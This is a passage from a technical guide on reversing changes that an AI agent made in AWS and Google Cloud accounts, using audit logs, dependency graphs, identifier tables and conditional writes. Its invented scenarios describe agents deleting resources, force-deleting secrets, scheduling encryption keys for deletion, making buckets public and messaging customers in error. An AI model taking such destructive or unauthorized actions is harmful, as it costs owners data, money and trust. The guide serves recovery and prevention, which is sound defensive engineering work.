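The right way to undo a bucket's deletion depends on the type of name. For a global name, the program should recreate the bucket immediately, even if restoring its files from backup takes another day, because an empty bucket stops anyone else from taking the name. For a reserved name, the program has more time, but its `CreateBucket` call must include the header that selects the reserved namespace. A program that rebuilt the call from the bucket's name alone could leave the header out.

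If another customer has already taken the deleted bucket's name, the program has to put the data in a bucket with a new name and update every application that uses the old one. An S3 request can include the ID of the account that should own the bucket, and S3 rejects the request if the owner is different. Applications that include this ID get an error instead of sending files to the other customer's bucket.

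### Access keys and encryption keys

Replacing a deleted AWS access key creates a new key with a new identifier and secret. The user's permissions stay the same, but every program that signed its requests with the old key needs the new one. CloudTrail can help find those programs, because its entries for signed requests include the access key's identifier, the source address and the user agent. Searching for the old identifier gives a list of machines and tools that used it. If data events are switched off, a backup script that only uploads files to S3 would be missing from that list.

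A lost encryption key is harder to replace. AWS's Key Management Service (KMS) generates the secret part of a key and normally doesn't reveal it. Replaying the `CreateKey` call produces a key with the same settings, such as its description and access policy, but a different secret, so the new key can't decrypt anything the old one encrypted.

Applications often refer to a KMS key by an alias, such as `alias/shop-data`, which the customer can point to another key. If an undo program points the alias to a replacement key, the shop can encrypt and read new orders without errors. The failure appears only when somebody opens an older order or restores an older backup that was encrypted with the original key. AWS delays key deletion, so the program should first check whether it can still cancel the deletion and keep the original.

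### The table from old to new identifiers

An undo program should record every replacement as soon as the provider's response arrives:

| Kind | Old value | New value | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security group | `sg-0aaa` | `sg-0bbb` | Replace |
| AWS role | `AROAOLDEXAMPLE` | `AROANEWEXAMPLE` | Save each policy again with the role's ARN |
| Google service account | uid 1234 | uid 9876 | Grant the same roles to the plain email |
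| Elastic IP, reclaimed | 203.0.113.3 | 203.0.113.3 | Attach it to the machine again |
| DNS zone | `Z0OLD` | `Z0NEW` | Replace, and update the name servers at the registrar |
| KMS key | `key-old` | `key-new` | Use only for new data |

The table needs a row for the role even though the role's name and ARN are unchanged. If the table held only visible names, it would show no difference, and the program would not fix the broken policies.

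The program first applies the table to the rest of its own plan. Suppose a database's firewall group had a rule that admitted traffic from `sg-0aaa`, and the agent revoked that rule and then deleted `sg-0aaa`. Inverting the revocation produces an authorize call with `sg-0aaa` as the source, but that group no longer exists. After recreating the group, the program has to send the authorize call with the new group's identifier, `sg-0bbb`.

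Next, the program searches for references in resources that the agent never touched. It can start with the log, where any request that contains `sg-0aaa` points to a possible reference. But the log may not go back far enough, and it omits some places that could hold the old identifier, such as a Lambda function's environment variables, so the program also has to read the current settings of the account's resources. Some of these settings can't be edited in place. To update a launch template, for instance, the program has to create a new version with `sg-0bbb` and make sure that launches use it.

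The replacement should match whole values of the right kind, because replacing the text 203.0.113.3 everywhere would also corrupt 203.0.113.30. Old log entries should stay unchanged, since they correctly describe the old resource.

The table remains useful after the undo. If another agent changes the group `web` in October, a backward search for `sg-0bbb` stops at the group's creation in September, and earlier values are logged under `sg-0aaa`. The creation call may not contain every setting, because the undo may have added some with later calls, which are also logged under `sg-0bbb`. To find out who originally opened a port, and why, a person needs the table to continue the search under `sg-0aaa`.

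### References outside the account

Some references are in systems that the cloud customer can neither search nor change. Frichette points out in *Why Recreating an IAM Role Doesn't Restore Trust* that recreating a role can disrupt cross-account access and integrations with other companies. For example, a software vendor may use one role to reach all its customers' AWS accounts, where each customer has a trust policy that admits that role. If an agent deletes the role and the vendor recreates it, every customer has to save its trust policy again.

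The vendor's log can help identify the customers. When a role in one account assumes a role in another, CloudTrail records the `AssumeRole` call in both accounts, so entries made under the old `billing-job` show which outside roles it had been using. Failed calls after the recreation can show more of these roles, though each failure is also an interruption that a customer may have noticed.

References to addresses leave less evidence in the audit log. A bank might accept connections only from 203.0.113.3, but that rule is in the bank's firewall, and the customer's audit log doesn't cover ordinary network traffic. The log also doesn't record name servers set at an outside registrar or hostnames in installed apps. The undo plan can list each changed address with the people who may depend on it only if somebody knows who they are. A team can prepare by keeping a record of every address and role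 it gives to an outside party.

### Undeleting the original

An undelete call brings back the original resource, so there is nothing to add to the table. For a Google service account, it restores the same numeric ID. The account also keeps its roles, according to Google Cloud's *Delete and undelete service accounts*. In access policies, the `deleted:` form changes back to the plain email, according to a passage from Google's API reference quoted in a Red Hat bug report (Dahiya, 2019).

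The call requires the numeric ID, because several deleted accounts may have had the same email. The ID is in the log entry for the deletion:

```
methodName:    DeleteServiceAccount
resourceName:  .../serviceAccounts/123456789012345678901

inverse:       serviceAccounts.undelete(123456789012345678901)
```

Like the entry for deleting a firewall rule by name, the entry contains none of the account's settings. It is still enough to construct the inverse call, because Google Cloud keeps the deleted account for a limited period and the call only has to identify it. Under the two-before-states test, accounts with different settings leave different after-states because the retained copies differ.

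Recreating a deleted account can block undeleting it, which is the better option. Google Cloud won't undelete an account while another one has the same email, so an engineer who has created a replacement for `reports-job` must delete the replacement before undeleting the original. An undo program should therefore check for an undelete call before it replays any creation.

Google Cloud says only that an undelete is usually possible under these conditions. Before deleting a working replacement, the program should save the replacement's roles so that it can create another one if the undelete fails. If the undelete succeeds, the original will lack any role that the engineer granted only to the replacement, and somebody has to decide whether `reports-job` should have it.

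## Dependent resources and the running of inverse calls

An agent that sets up a website may create a network, launch a machine in it and put a load balancer in front, all in one task. Undoing the task takes many inverse calls, and the provider rejects some of them if they come in the wrong order. The simplest rule is to undo the last call first:

```
s₀  -- a -->    s₁  -- b -->    s₂        the agent's calls
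s₀  <-- a⁻¹ --  s₁  <-- b⁻¹ --  s₂        the undo
```

Each inverse then starts from the state it was built for. This works if the program has the true order of the calls, each call finished before the next began, and the log records everything the calls changed. Any of these conditions can fail in the cloud.

### Where reverse order breaks down

CloudTrail entries don't arrive in call order, and several calls can share a timestamp, but identifiers often show which call came first. If a `RunInstances` request contains `subnet-0b2`, it must have come after the `CreateSubnet` call whose response contained that identifier. Two overwrites of the same setting have no such link, but if the agent made both, their order doesn't matter, because the undo should restore the value from before either of them.

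Calls can also overlap, because agent software may send several requests at once and many operations continue after the response. `TerminateInstances` returns while the machine is still shutting down, and the machine stays in its subnet and security group until the shutdown finishes. An undo that sends the next deletion as soon as it gets a response can therefore fail even if its calls are in the right order.

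If an agent and an engineer overwrite the same setting at almost the same moment, the timestamps may not match the order in which the service applied the two writes. The live value shows which write was applied last. If it is the engineer's, the program should leave the setting alone because the agent's value is already gone.

Deleting one resource can also delete others. According to AWS's *DeleteVpc*, deleting a VPC also deletes its default security group, route table and network access control list (ACL), a set of rules that filters traffic in and out of subnets. According to AWS's *DeleteLoadBalancer*, deleting a load balancer also deletes its listeners, which set the ports it accepts traffic on and where that traffic goes. The agent makes no separate call to delete any of these, so a program that relies on finding one deletion call per lost resource will miss them.

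| Logged call | What disappears with it | Where the undo finds it |
|---|---|---|
| `DeleteVpc` | Default security group, route table and network ACL | Earlier calls that changed their rules or routes |
| `DeleteLoadBalancer` | Listeners | Earlier `CreateListener` and `ModifyListener` calls |
| `TerminateInstances` | Attached volumes with the delete-on-termination setting | A snapshot or backup, if there is one |

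A new VPC comes with its own default security group, route table and network ACL, so the program should edit those instead of creating more. If a team had removed every rule from the old default group, the new one will again let its members connect to one another, so the program has to find the team's revocations in the log and repeat them.

Deleting a VPC in the console also deletes its subnets, security groups and internet gateways, according to AWS's *Delete your VPC*. A caller on the command line has to delete those first with separate calls, each of which has its own log entry.

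The log can also show more deletions than actually happened. `DeleteLoadBalancer` succeeds even if the load balancer no longer exists, so an agent that repeats the call after a timeout produces two successful entries for one deletion. The program should rebuild each lost resource only once.

### One network in both directions

The following invented log is in the order in which an agent built a small website. The arrows lead to the identifier or name of the new resource:

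```
CreateVpc                                    -> vpc-0a1
CreateSubnet          vpc-0a1                -> subnet-0b2
CreateSecurityGroup   vpc-0a1                -> sg-0c3
RunInstances          subnet-0b2, sg-0c3     -> i-0d4
CreateTargetGroup     vpc-0a1                -> tg-web
RegisterTargets       tg-web, i-0d4
CreateLoadBalancer    subnet-0b2, sg-0c3     -> lb-web
CreateListener        lb-web, forward to tg-web
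```

A target group is a list of machines that receive a load balancer's traffic. Whenever a request contains an identifier from an earlier response, one resource depends on another. Collecting these links gives a dependency graph:

```
subnet            needs   network
security group    needs   network
instance          needs   subnet, security group
load balancer     needs   subnet, security group, instance
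```

The load balancer's link to the instance runs through the target group.

To remove what the agent built, the program repeatedly deletes a resource that no remaining resource depends on. At the start, only the load balancer qualifies. The program then deletes the instance, followed by the security group and the subnet in either order, and finally the network. To rebuild what an agent deleted, the program repeatedly creates a resource whose dependencies already exist, which gives the opposite order.

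| Step | Removing what the agent built | Rebuilding what the agent deleted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `DeleteLoadBalancer`, then `DeleteTargetGroup` | `CreateVpc` |
| 2 | `TerminateInstances`, then wait until the machine is gone | `CreateSubnet`, and `CreateSecurityGroup` with its rules |
| 3 | `DeleteSecurityGroup` and `DeleteSubnet` | `RunInstances`, then wait until the machine is running |
| 4 | `DeleteVpc` | `CreateTargetGroup`, `RegisterTargets`, `CreateLoadBalancer`, `CreateListener` |

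Each step of the rebuild has to use the new identifiers from earlier steps. The rebuild also has to reconfigure all of the load balancer's settings, as AWS's *DeleteLoadBalancer* (2012) warns for an older type of load balancer.

AWS's own instructions for deleting a network fit this order. Load balancers and machines must be deleted first because their network interfaces connect them to a subnet. AWS creates some of these interfaces itself, so the agent's calls may not include their creation. The graph allows the security group and the subnet to be deleted in either order, so the inverse calls can follow AWS's instructions, which put the security group first.

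AWS enforces most dependencies between resources, but not all. It refuses to delete a subnet that still contains a machine, but it lets a caller terminate the only machine behind a working load balancer. Suppose the agent terminated the machine and then deleted the load balancer. Undoing these calls in reverse order would recreate the load balancer first, and visitors would get errors until the machine was ready. Following the dependency graph instead recreates the machine first.

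The program can also use the graph to avoid unnecessary calls. If the agent created a second subnet and later deleted it, strict reversal would recreate the subnet and then delete it. The program can drop both calls from the plan if nothing else changed in between.

An agent may also have replaced one resource with another. If it deleted the old web server and launched a new one, the undo should launch a copy of the old server, direct the load balancer to it and only then terminate the agent's server, so that the site stays up. This order doesn't work for resources that can't exist at the same time. Two subnets in a VPC can't have overlapping address ranges, for instance, so if the agent's subnet overlaps the old one's range, the undo has to delete it before recreating the old subnet.

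A colleague may have started using something the agent built, for example by launching a machine in `subnet-0b2`. Deleting the subnet then fails with `DependencyViolation`. A cleanup script that deletes whatever blocks it would terminate the colleague's machine. The undo should instead keep everything the machine needs (the subnet, the network and the machine's security group) and report these resources as unresolved.

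### Two firewall groups that refer to each other

Suppose the security group `web` admits traffic from the group `db`, and `db` admits traffic from `web`. Each rule contains the other group's identifier, so neither group can come first with its rules complete. The program has to treat the groups and their rules as separate resources. An empty group needs only the network, while a rule needs both groups:

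```
rebuild   1   CreateSecurityGroup(web)    -> sg-0e7
              CreateSecurityGroup(db)     -> sg-0f8
          2   AuthorizeSecurityGroupIngress(sg-0e7, source sg-0f8)
              AuthorizeSecurityGroupIngress(sg-0f8, source sg-0e7)

remove    1   RevokeSecurityGroupIngress(sg-0e7, source sg-0f8)
              RevokeSecurityGroupIngress(sg-0f8, source sg-0e7)
          2   DeleteSecurityGroup(sg-0e7)
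              DeleteSecurityGroup(sg-0f8)
```

AWS's CloudFormation, a service that builds resources from a template, has the same problem. It rejects a template in which two security groups contain rules that refer to each other, and AWS tells customers to declare the rules as separate resources. Even a single group that admits traffic from its own members needs two steps, because the group has no identifier until AWS creates it.

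The log of the deletion may show only half of the cycle. An agent can revoke the rule in `db`, delete `web`, and then delete `db`. Deleting `web` also deletes its rule without a revocation entry, so the program has to recover that rule with a backward search.

A rule in another VPC can also block the deletion of a security group. When a peering connection links two VPCs, a group in one may have a rule that admits traffic from a group in the other. According to AWS's *Why can't I delete a security group*, the `DescribeSecurityGroupReferences` operation finds such references. The other VPC may belong to a different team, which should decide whether to remove its rule.

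When CloudFormation changes a firewall rule, it removes the old version before adding the new one, so the firewall briefly drops traffic that both versions allow. An undo program can choose the order. If the agent opened a port to the whole internet, removing the new rule first closes the port immediately, which is worth a short interruption. Adding the old rule first is better when the agent narrowed a rule too far, because it restores the lost traffic sooner.

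### Changes the provider makes in response

Some entries come from the provider's own services, which react to a setting that the agent changed. In this invented log, an agent raises an Auto Scaling group's target size from 4 machines to 20, and AWS launches the other 16:

```
10:02:11   SetDesiredCapacity   web-fleet, 20     caller: agent
10:02:40   RunInstances         16 machines       caller: autoscaling.amazonaws.com
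```

A program that inverted both log entries, newest first, would begin by terminating the 16 machines. The group's target would still be 20, so AWS would start launching replacements before the program finished. The correct undo is one call that sets the target back to 4, after which AWS terminates 16 machines itself. These may include some of the original four. If those matter, the program can first protect them from removal with `SetInstanceProtection`.

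If the agent lowers an Auto Scaling group's target size from 20 to 2, AWS terminates 18 machines. Replaying their launches with `RunInstances` would create 18 machines outside the group and leave the group with only 2. Restoring the target to 20 makes AWS launch new machines in the group with its current settings. The exact target matters little if a scaling policy adjusts it to the load. The program should also check whether the agent changed the group's minimum or maximum size, because AWS keeps the group within those limits but won't restore them.

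CloudTrail can identify the calling service in the `invokedBy` field or in place of the source address. The program should use this information to separate the provider's calls from the agent's, restore the setting that the service follows, and wait for the service to finish. It then has to read the resources, because restoring the setting doesn't reverse everything. For example, it doesn't bring back any disks that were deleted with the 18 machines.

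### Permission for each inverse call

Being able to make a change doesn't mean being able to reverse it. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three requirements for exact restoration: somebody must have recorded the full earlier state, whoever runs the undo must be able to write it back without another person's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. Waghmare and Sufi note that an audit log may meet the first requirement but neither of the others.

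AWS's own automation illustrates the second requirement. Compute Optimizer, a service that recommends cheaper or faster settings, can delete unused EBS volumes (EC2's virtual disks). AWS's *ComputeOptimizerAutomationServiceRolePolicy* lists the service's permissions. A separate statement, `RollbackEBSVolumeDeletion`, allows it to create volumes, because permission to delete a volume doesn't include permission to create a replacement.

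An undo plan needs a list of the permissions its calls require and a role that holds them all. Using a role other than the agent's avoids giving the agent extra permissions just to undo its work. If the undo program runs under permissions that the agent changed, the call that restores those permissions may have to come last, or the program could lock itself out halfway through.

On EC2, a dry run can test in advance whether the program has the permissions an inverse call needs, but the real call may still fail. For example, passing a dry run of `DeleteVpc` doesn't show that the network is empty. The program also can't fully test a rebuild in advance, because the request that launches a machine needs the identifier of a subnet that doesn't exist yet.

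### Comparing the present state with the agent's after-state

Between the agent's change and the undo, other people may have changed the same resource. The program should compare three values for each attribute:

```
B = value before the agent's change
A = value after the agent's change
P = present value

P = A    -> write B
P = B    -> nothing to do
other    -> leave P alone and report it
```

The agent widened the Compute Engine firewall rule `allow-admin`, leaving it with the address range 0.0.0.0/0, ports 22 and 3389, and priority 10. If an engineer then narrowed the range to 198.51.100.0/24, the program should keep the engineer's range, restore port 22 as the only port, and set the priority back to 1000. Restoring all the old settings would replace the engineer's range with the original range, 10.20.0.0/16.

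An engineer may have decided to keep the agent's value even when P equals A. For example, the engineer might have reviewed the agent's priority of 10 and deliberately sent the same value again. Only the log shows this second write, so the program should also search for later successful writes to each attribute and show any it finds to a person. Settings can also depend on each other. The engineer may have chosen the new range because port 3389 was open to it, so the report should include the whole rule, not just the attribute in dispute.

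Waghmare and Sufi tested what happens to later work during an undo. Both work at Two Much Labs, which built the tool they were evaluating. The tool sorts an agent's calls into five classes by how far they can be reversed. Their tests used small local files and databases, not cloud resources. For the file tests, they prepared four versions of a text file, combining two character sets with two styles of line ending. They ran each version through four scenarios under three recovery policies, for a total of 48 observations.

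One policy restored the whole saved file regardless of later edits. Another restored it only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit. The third used a three-way merge, which compares the saved, edited and current versions and tries to remove only the agent's edit. Each outcome in the table was the same for all four files.

| Scenario | Restore the whole file | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
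|---|---|---|---|
| No later edit | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| Later edit in another paragraph | Later work erased | No restoration; later work kept | Agent's edit removed; later work kept |
| Later edit on the same line | Later work erased | No restoration; later work kept | No restoration; later work kept |
| No saved copy available | Agent's edit withheld | Agent's edit withheld | Agent's edit withheld |

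The recovery policies were part of the test software. The company's tool only required a saved copy before the edit, which explains the last row. The 48 observations show how each policy fails, but they don't measure how often an undo succeeds in practice, because the files are near-copies of each other and the scenarios were hand-picked. The same mechanisms exist in the cloud. For example, sending an old bucket policy with `PutBucketPolicy` is a whole-file restoration, so it erases any statement that a colleague has added since.

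Another test in the paper used Git, which stores successive versions of files as commits. An agent made a commit, and a contributor then added another. An undo aimed at "the latest commit" removed the contributor's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place. A cloud undo that relies on a relative label such as "previous version" can make the same mistake, so it should name the exact version.

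### Conditional writes

Comparing the states protects changes that people made before the program read the resource, but someone could still change the resource between that read and the program's write. A conditional write protects those later changes too, because the service accepts the write only if the resource is still in the expected state.

Google Cloud's access policies have an etag for this purpose, and some Compute Engine resources have a similar value called a fingerprint. Suppose an agent added the key `debug` to a machine's metadata. `setMetadata` replaces all of the machine's metadata at once, so the undo has to send back everything it wants to keep:

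```
read:     role = web, debug = on            fingerprint f1
write:    setMetadata(role = web,           fingerprint f1)

accepted if the current fingerprint is still f1
rejected if somebody has changed the metadata since the read
```

Without the fingerprint, the second call would erase a key that a colleague added between the two calls. After a rejection, the program has to read the metadata again and repeat the comparison with the agent's after-state. Resending the old request with a new fingerprint would still erase the colleague's key.

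AWS has no mechanism common to all its services for rejecting an update if the resource has changed since it was read. CloudFront, its content delivery service, requires the current etag for updates, but S3's `PutBucketPolicy` doesn't accept one. On Route 53, pairing a `DELETE` with a `CREATE` in one change batch gives the same protection.

Waghmare and Sufi tested a similar check in SQLite. Their undo changed a row back only if it still contained the agent's value. The undo worked and preserved another writer's change to a different row, but when the other writer had changed the same row, it matched nothing and left the later value alone. They tested each case on two databases. In all the studies with later writers, the changes came one after another, so the results don't cover simultaneous writes.

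For an AWS call with no such check, the best a program can do is read the resource, compare it with the expected state and write immediately. It should then search the log for anyone else's write between that read and its own write, which can detect a collision but not prevent it. It should repeat the search later, because log entries can arrive late.

### When a step fails

A call that returns an error may still have changed something. According to AWS's *TerminateInstances*, a request with one incorrect machine identifier terminates nothing. Termination protection has a different effect if the request covers machines in several availability zones, which are separate groups of data centers within a region:

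| Machine | Zone | Protected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `i-0a1` | a | Yes | Keeps running |
| `i-0b2` | a | No | Keeps running |
| `i-0c3` | b | No | Terminated |

The request fails, but it still terminates `i-0c3`. A program that discards every failed log entry would therefore miss this loss. When a request to terminate several machines fails, the program should keep the entry and check each machine. It can avoid the problem in its own plan by terminating one machine per call.

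A timeout is harder to interpret, because the provider may have carried out the call even though no response arrived. Repeating a deletion is usually safe if it names an identifier that AWS never reuses. Repeating a creation can produce a second resource, so if the operation accepts a client token, the program should send one with each creation and use the same token for the retry. It should also save each step and its result before it begins the next one, so that it can resume without guessing if it crashes.

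After a failure, the dependency graph shows which steps can continue. If AWS refuses to launch the web server because the account has reached its machine limit, the load balancer has to wait for the server, but the program can still restore an unrelated DNS record. Undoing the steps that succeeded is rarely useful, since it would bring back the agent's mistake. An exception is when a half-finished repair leaves a system more exposed than before, such as when a machine is running but its firewall rules are still missing.

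### The final check

A success response may mean only that the provider has accepted the request, so the program has to read each resource afterwards and compare it with the state the plan was meant to produce. If the two don't match, the program should wait a few seconds and read again before declaring a failure, because EC2 can return slightly outdated information just after a change.

The check has to cover other people's later work as well as the agent's mistake. In another of Waghmare and Sufi's SQLite tests, an agent created a table and somebody else then added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to exactly its original state, so a check against that state would have passed even though the other person's row was gone. To guard against this, a program needs a list of the changes others have made since the agent's first call, and has to confirm that each one is still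 there.

The check after the inverse calls should also look for leftover resources. In the website example, deleting the load balancer leaves the target group behind, because AWS treats the target group as a separate resource. Comparing the settings of individual resources may not reveal a missing rule or an old hostname, so somebody should also open a rebuilt website from outside the network.

### A rollback that AWS built in

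Compute Optimizer has its own rollback for changes it makes to EBS volumes. Customers can apply its recommendations one at a time or, since November 2025, on a recurring schedule (AWS, 2025). The two supported actions are upgrading a volume to a newer type and deleting a volume that no machine has used for at least 32 days, after saving a snapshot. Each action is an automation event with an identifier, and the `RollbackAutomationEvent` call reverses it.

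An agent with the right permissions can start one of these actions through the API. The sample log entries that AWS publishes don't name any volume. These are the relevant fields from two separate events:

```
eventName:          StartAutomationEvent
requestParameters:  recommendedActionId aa112223333a4444
responseElements:   eventId a12cb3d4e5f67g0h, status READY

eventName:          RollbackAutomationEvent
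requestParameters:  eventId a52cb5d6d8f24e0c, clientToken ...
responseElements:   eventId a52cb5d6d8f24e0c,
                    eventStatus ROLLBACK_READY
```

The program can build the inverse, `RollbackAutomationEvent(eventId = a12cb3d4e5f67g0h)`, from the first entry alone. As with undeleting a Google service account, it doesn't need the old settings because the service has kept them.

According to AWS's *Automation events*, rolling back a type upgrade changes the volume back to its previous type, and rolling back a deletion creates a new volume from the snapshot and restores the tags that users had added. The new volume has a different identifier, so creating it is a compensating call. The data should be complete, because no machine was writing to the volume when Compute Optimizer took the snapshot.

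Before reversing an upgrade, Compute Optimizer checks that the volume's configuration has not changed since the upgrade. If it has, the rollback fails and leaves the later change in place for a person to deal with. This is the "restore only if unchanged" policy from the file tests.

AWS allows four modifications of a volume in any 24 hours. Upgrades and rollbacks both count, so two upgrades and their rollbacks reach the limit. Rolling back a deletion requires the original snapshot and fails if somebody has deleted it. An agent told to cut storage costs might well delete old snapshots. According to AWS (2026), Compute Optimizer has tagged each rollback snapshot with the identifier of its automation event since February 2026, so a cleanup script can recognize and skip them.

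A caller can roll back an event only if its status is `Complete`. The response `ROLLBACK_READY` means the rollback hasn't started, so the program has to keep checking until the rollback finishes or fails. AWS's *RollbackAutomationEvent* spells the same status `RollbackReady`, so a program that matches the status text exactly should accept both forms.

The rollback covers only changes that Compute Optimizer made. If an agent calls `DeleteVolume` directly, the feature takes no snapshot and there is no automation event to reverse. A team could give its agent permission to start automation events but not to call `DeleteVolume`. The agent could then remove only volumes that Compute Optimizer had recommended for deletion, and each removal would begin with a snapshot.

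## Calls with no inverse

Compute Optimizer can reverse a volume's deletion because it saves a snapshot first. Most destructive calls are made without a snapshot, and some have effects that a snapshot couldn't reverse. An agent may have deleted the only copy of some data, or the key that decrypts it. It may have exposed private information to outsiders, or done something that took effect outside the account, such as sending a message or making a purchase. None of these actions has an inverse call, though a compensating call can often limit the harm.

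Many deletions become final only after a recovery window of days or weeks, so an undo program should check whether that window is still open before it treats the resource as unrecoverable.

### Data deleted with its backups

In this invented entry, an agent deletes an RDS database in the most destructive way:

```
eventName:          DeleteDBInstance
requestParameters:  dBInstanceIdentifier shop,
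                    skipFinalSnapshot true,
                    deleteAutomatedBackups true

inverse:            none
```

RDS takes automated backups while a database runs, and customers can save manual snapshots. RDS can also take a final snapshot when it deletes the database. Setting `skipFinalSnapshot` to true skips that snapshot, and setting `deleteAutomatedBackups` to true removes the automated backups, but neither setting deletes manual snapshots.

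| `skipFinalSnapshot` | `deleteAutomatedBackups` | What the program can restore from |
|---|---|---|
| false or absent | either | The final snapshot, which the request names |
| true | false | The automated backups, until their retention period ends |
| true | true or absent | Manual snapshots and copies outside RDS, if there are any |

RDS takes a final snapshot unless the caller declines it, but it normally removes the automated backups unless the caller asks to keep them. If a log entry doesn't mention `deleteAutomatedBackups`, the automated backups were probably removed.

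The call fails the two-before-states test if RDS kept no copy, but passes if RDS took a final snapshot. The program should still search for later `DeleteDBSnapshot` calls, since an agent that is cleaning up may delete the snapshot minutes after RDS creates it.

The compensating call is `RestoreDBInstanceFromDBSnapshot` with the newest manual snapshot, which recovers the data as of that snapshot. If no snapshot exists, replaying the creation call produces an empty database, and people have to refill it with whatever data other systems hold.

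Secrets Manager has a safer default. Unless the caller specifies otherwise, it keeps a deleted secret for 30 days, according to AWS's *DeleteSecret*. The caller can choose a shorter window, down to 7 days, or no window at all:

```
eventName:          DeleteSecret
requestParameters:  secretId shop-db, recoveryWindowInDays 7
inverse:            RestoreSecret(SecretId = shop-db), for 7 days

eventName:          DeleteSecret
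requestParameters:  secretId shop-db, forceDeleteWithoutRecovery true
inverse:            none
```

An agent can easily go from a recoverable deletion to a permanent one. Suppose it deletes `shop-db` so that it can create a new secret with the same name. The name stays unavailable in the console until the recovery window ends, and AWS tells customers who want the secret gone immediately to use `ForceDeleteWithoutRecovery`. An agent that looked up the problem might follow that advice. An undo program that read only the first deletion in the log would then plan a `RestoreSecret` call for a secret that no longer exists, so it has to read every later deletion of the same secret too. AWS permission policies can test for the `ForceDeleteWithoutRecovery` parameter, so a team can deny its agent forced deletions.

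A successful forced deletion doesn't prove that there was anything to delete. According to AWS, the call doesn't return a "not found" error if the secret never existed or had already been deleted.

If the lost secret was a database password, the remedy is to set a new password in the database and store it. A key issued by another company has to come from that company again.

### Destroyed encryption keys

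Deleting an encryption key can make data unreadable without changing a byte of it. AWS KMS requires a waiting period of 7 to 30 days before it deletes a key, and AWS gives 30 days as the default. The agent's call only starts the clock. These are the relevant fields of a sample entry in AWS's *ScheduleKeyDeletion*, with the inverse added:

```
eventTime:          2021-03-23T18:58:30Z
eventName:          ScheduleKeyDeletion
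requestParameters:  pendingWindowInDays 20, keyId 1234abcd-...
responseElements:   keyState PendingDeletion,
                    deletionDate Apr 12, 2021

inverse:            CancelKeyDeletion(KeyId = 1234abcd-...)
                    EnableKey(KeyId = 1234abcd-...), if the key
                        was enabled before
```

Cancelling the scheduled deletion of an AWS KMS key leaves the key disabled, according to AWS's *Cancel key deletion*, so applications can't use it until a second call enables it. A program that only cancelled the deletion would report success while every attempt to decrypt data with the key continued to fail.

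Sending `EnableKey` every time would be wrong too, because the entry doesn't show whether the key was enabled before the agent's call. A security team might have disabled the key in August after a suspected leak, and an agent looking for unused keys in September might have picked it because it was disabled. The program should cancel the deletion at once, which is safe because the key comes back disabled. It can then search backward through the log for the last `EnableKey` or `DisableKey` call to decide whether to re-enable the key.

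The program should read the deadline with `DescribeKey` instead of calculating it from the request. In another of AWS's sample entries, the request sets a window of 30 days but the response gives a deletion date 7 days later. For a key with replicas in other regions, the entry may contain no date, because the primary key's waiting period starts only after the last replica is deleted.

When the waiting period ends, AWS deletes the key, which no call can reverse, and logs a `DeleteKey` event. The sample events in AWS's *DeleteKey* list the caller as "AWS Internal" and have null request parameters. A search limited to the agent's own calls would miss this entry, so the program has to look for the key's ARN in the `resources` field.

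There are a few exceptions. Some customers generate a key's secret material themselves and import it into KMS. If they still have that material, AWS says they can create a working replacement for an asymmetric key, which has separate public and private halves, or for an HMAC key, which authenticates messages. The replacement has a new identifier, so policies and aliases need updating. This doesn't work for symmetric encryption keys, which use one secret to encrypt and decrypt, because KMS binds each piece of encrypted data to metadata unique to the original key. A new key with the same material can't decrypt that data.

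Some data may remain readable for a while after its KMS key is gone. AWS services typically encrypt a disk or file with a separate data key and use the KMS key only to unlock that data key. A running machine that has already unlocked its disk can therefore keep reading it until someone restarts the machine. The most useful compensation is then to copy the files to a disk encrypted under a different key before anyone stops the machine. Replacing the KMS key first and rebooting to apply the change would cut off the last access to the data.

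An asymmetric key can cause further losses after it is deleted. Anyone who downloaded its public key can continue to encrypt messages with it, and AWS notes that they get no warning. KMS can't detect this use either. CloudTrail entries may show who downloaded the public key, so the key's owner can contact them.

### Information that outsiders have seen

An undo program normally discards read-only calls because they change nothing. Reading a secret is an exception, since the value may have gone somewhere it shouldn't:

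```
eventName:          GetSecretValue
requestParameters:  secretId shop-db
responseElements:   null

compensating:       RotateSecret(SecretId = shop-db)
```

The entry shows that the agent read the secret but not what it did with the value. The agent may have used the password to connect to the database, as intended, or pasted it into a public bug report. Its transcript can help determine which. If the model runs on another company's servers, the value has probably left the customer's account simply because the software passed the tool's result to the model.

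Reading a password can't be undone, but `RotateSecret` can make the exposed password useless by replacing it in both the secret and the database. This works only if the secret has a rotation function set up. The program should wait for a `RotationSucceeded` event, which AWS logs separately from the call, because the rotation can still fail after AWS accepts the request. Later undo steps must not move the `AWSCURRENT` label back to the exposed version, because applications would then start using a leaked password, or one that no longer works.

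An exposed file can't be rotated like a leaked credential. Suppose an agent sends the `PutBucketPolicy` call that lets anyone read the `reports` bucket, and an engineer notices two days later. Restoring the old policy stops further downloads but doesn't remove copies people have already made. This is why Waghmare and Sufi say restoration can be exact only if no outsider has seen the change.

S3 data events would show which files outsiders downloaded, but only if the team had turned them on beforehand. Without them, the team can't tell how many people, if any, read the files, so it is safest to assume that everything in the bucket is public. The team still has to replace any credentials in the files and notify the people whose details they contain.

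### Messages sent and money spent

AWS's Simple Notification Service passes each message to all the subscribers of a topic, who may be people with email addresses or programs. An agent that confuses a test topic with a real one could tell every customer that their order has been cancelled:

```
eventName:          Publish
requestParameters:  topicArn .../shop-customers,
                    message HIDDEN_DUE_TO_SECURITY_REASONS
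responseElements:   messageId 7c1e...

compensating:       Publish(TopicArn = .../shop-customers,
                            Message = a correction)
```

A message sent with the Amazon SNS `Publish` call can't be recalled, so somebody has to send a correction. `Publish` is a data event, so a default CloudTrail log has no record of the message. Even when data events are logged, CloudTrail masks the message text, and whoever writes the correction has to find the original in the agent's transcript or ask somebody who received it. The correction reaches the people who are subscribed when it goes out, who may not be the same people who got the first message. The log of `Subscribe` and `Unsubscribe` calls can help identify anyone who has left. If a subscriber is a program that issues refunds, the correction won't reverse those refunds, and somebody has to trace them in the payment system.

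Some reversible calls incur charges that the inverse call does not refund. If an agent launches 40 large machines on Friday evening and an engineer finds them on Monday, `TerminateInstances` is the correct inverse and restores the account's earlier configuration, but the weekend's charges remain. The launch entry at least records the number, type and start time of the machines, which is enough to estimate the cost and support a request for a credit.

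A direct purchase is worse because it commits the customer to future payments. `PurchaseReservedInstancesOffering` reserves one or three years of EC2 use in return for a discount, and AWS doesn't offer a call that cancels the reservation. The owner of a standard reservation may be able to sell the rest of the term to another customer through `CreateReservedInstancesListing`, probably at a loss.

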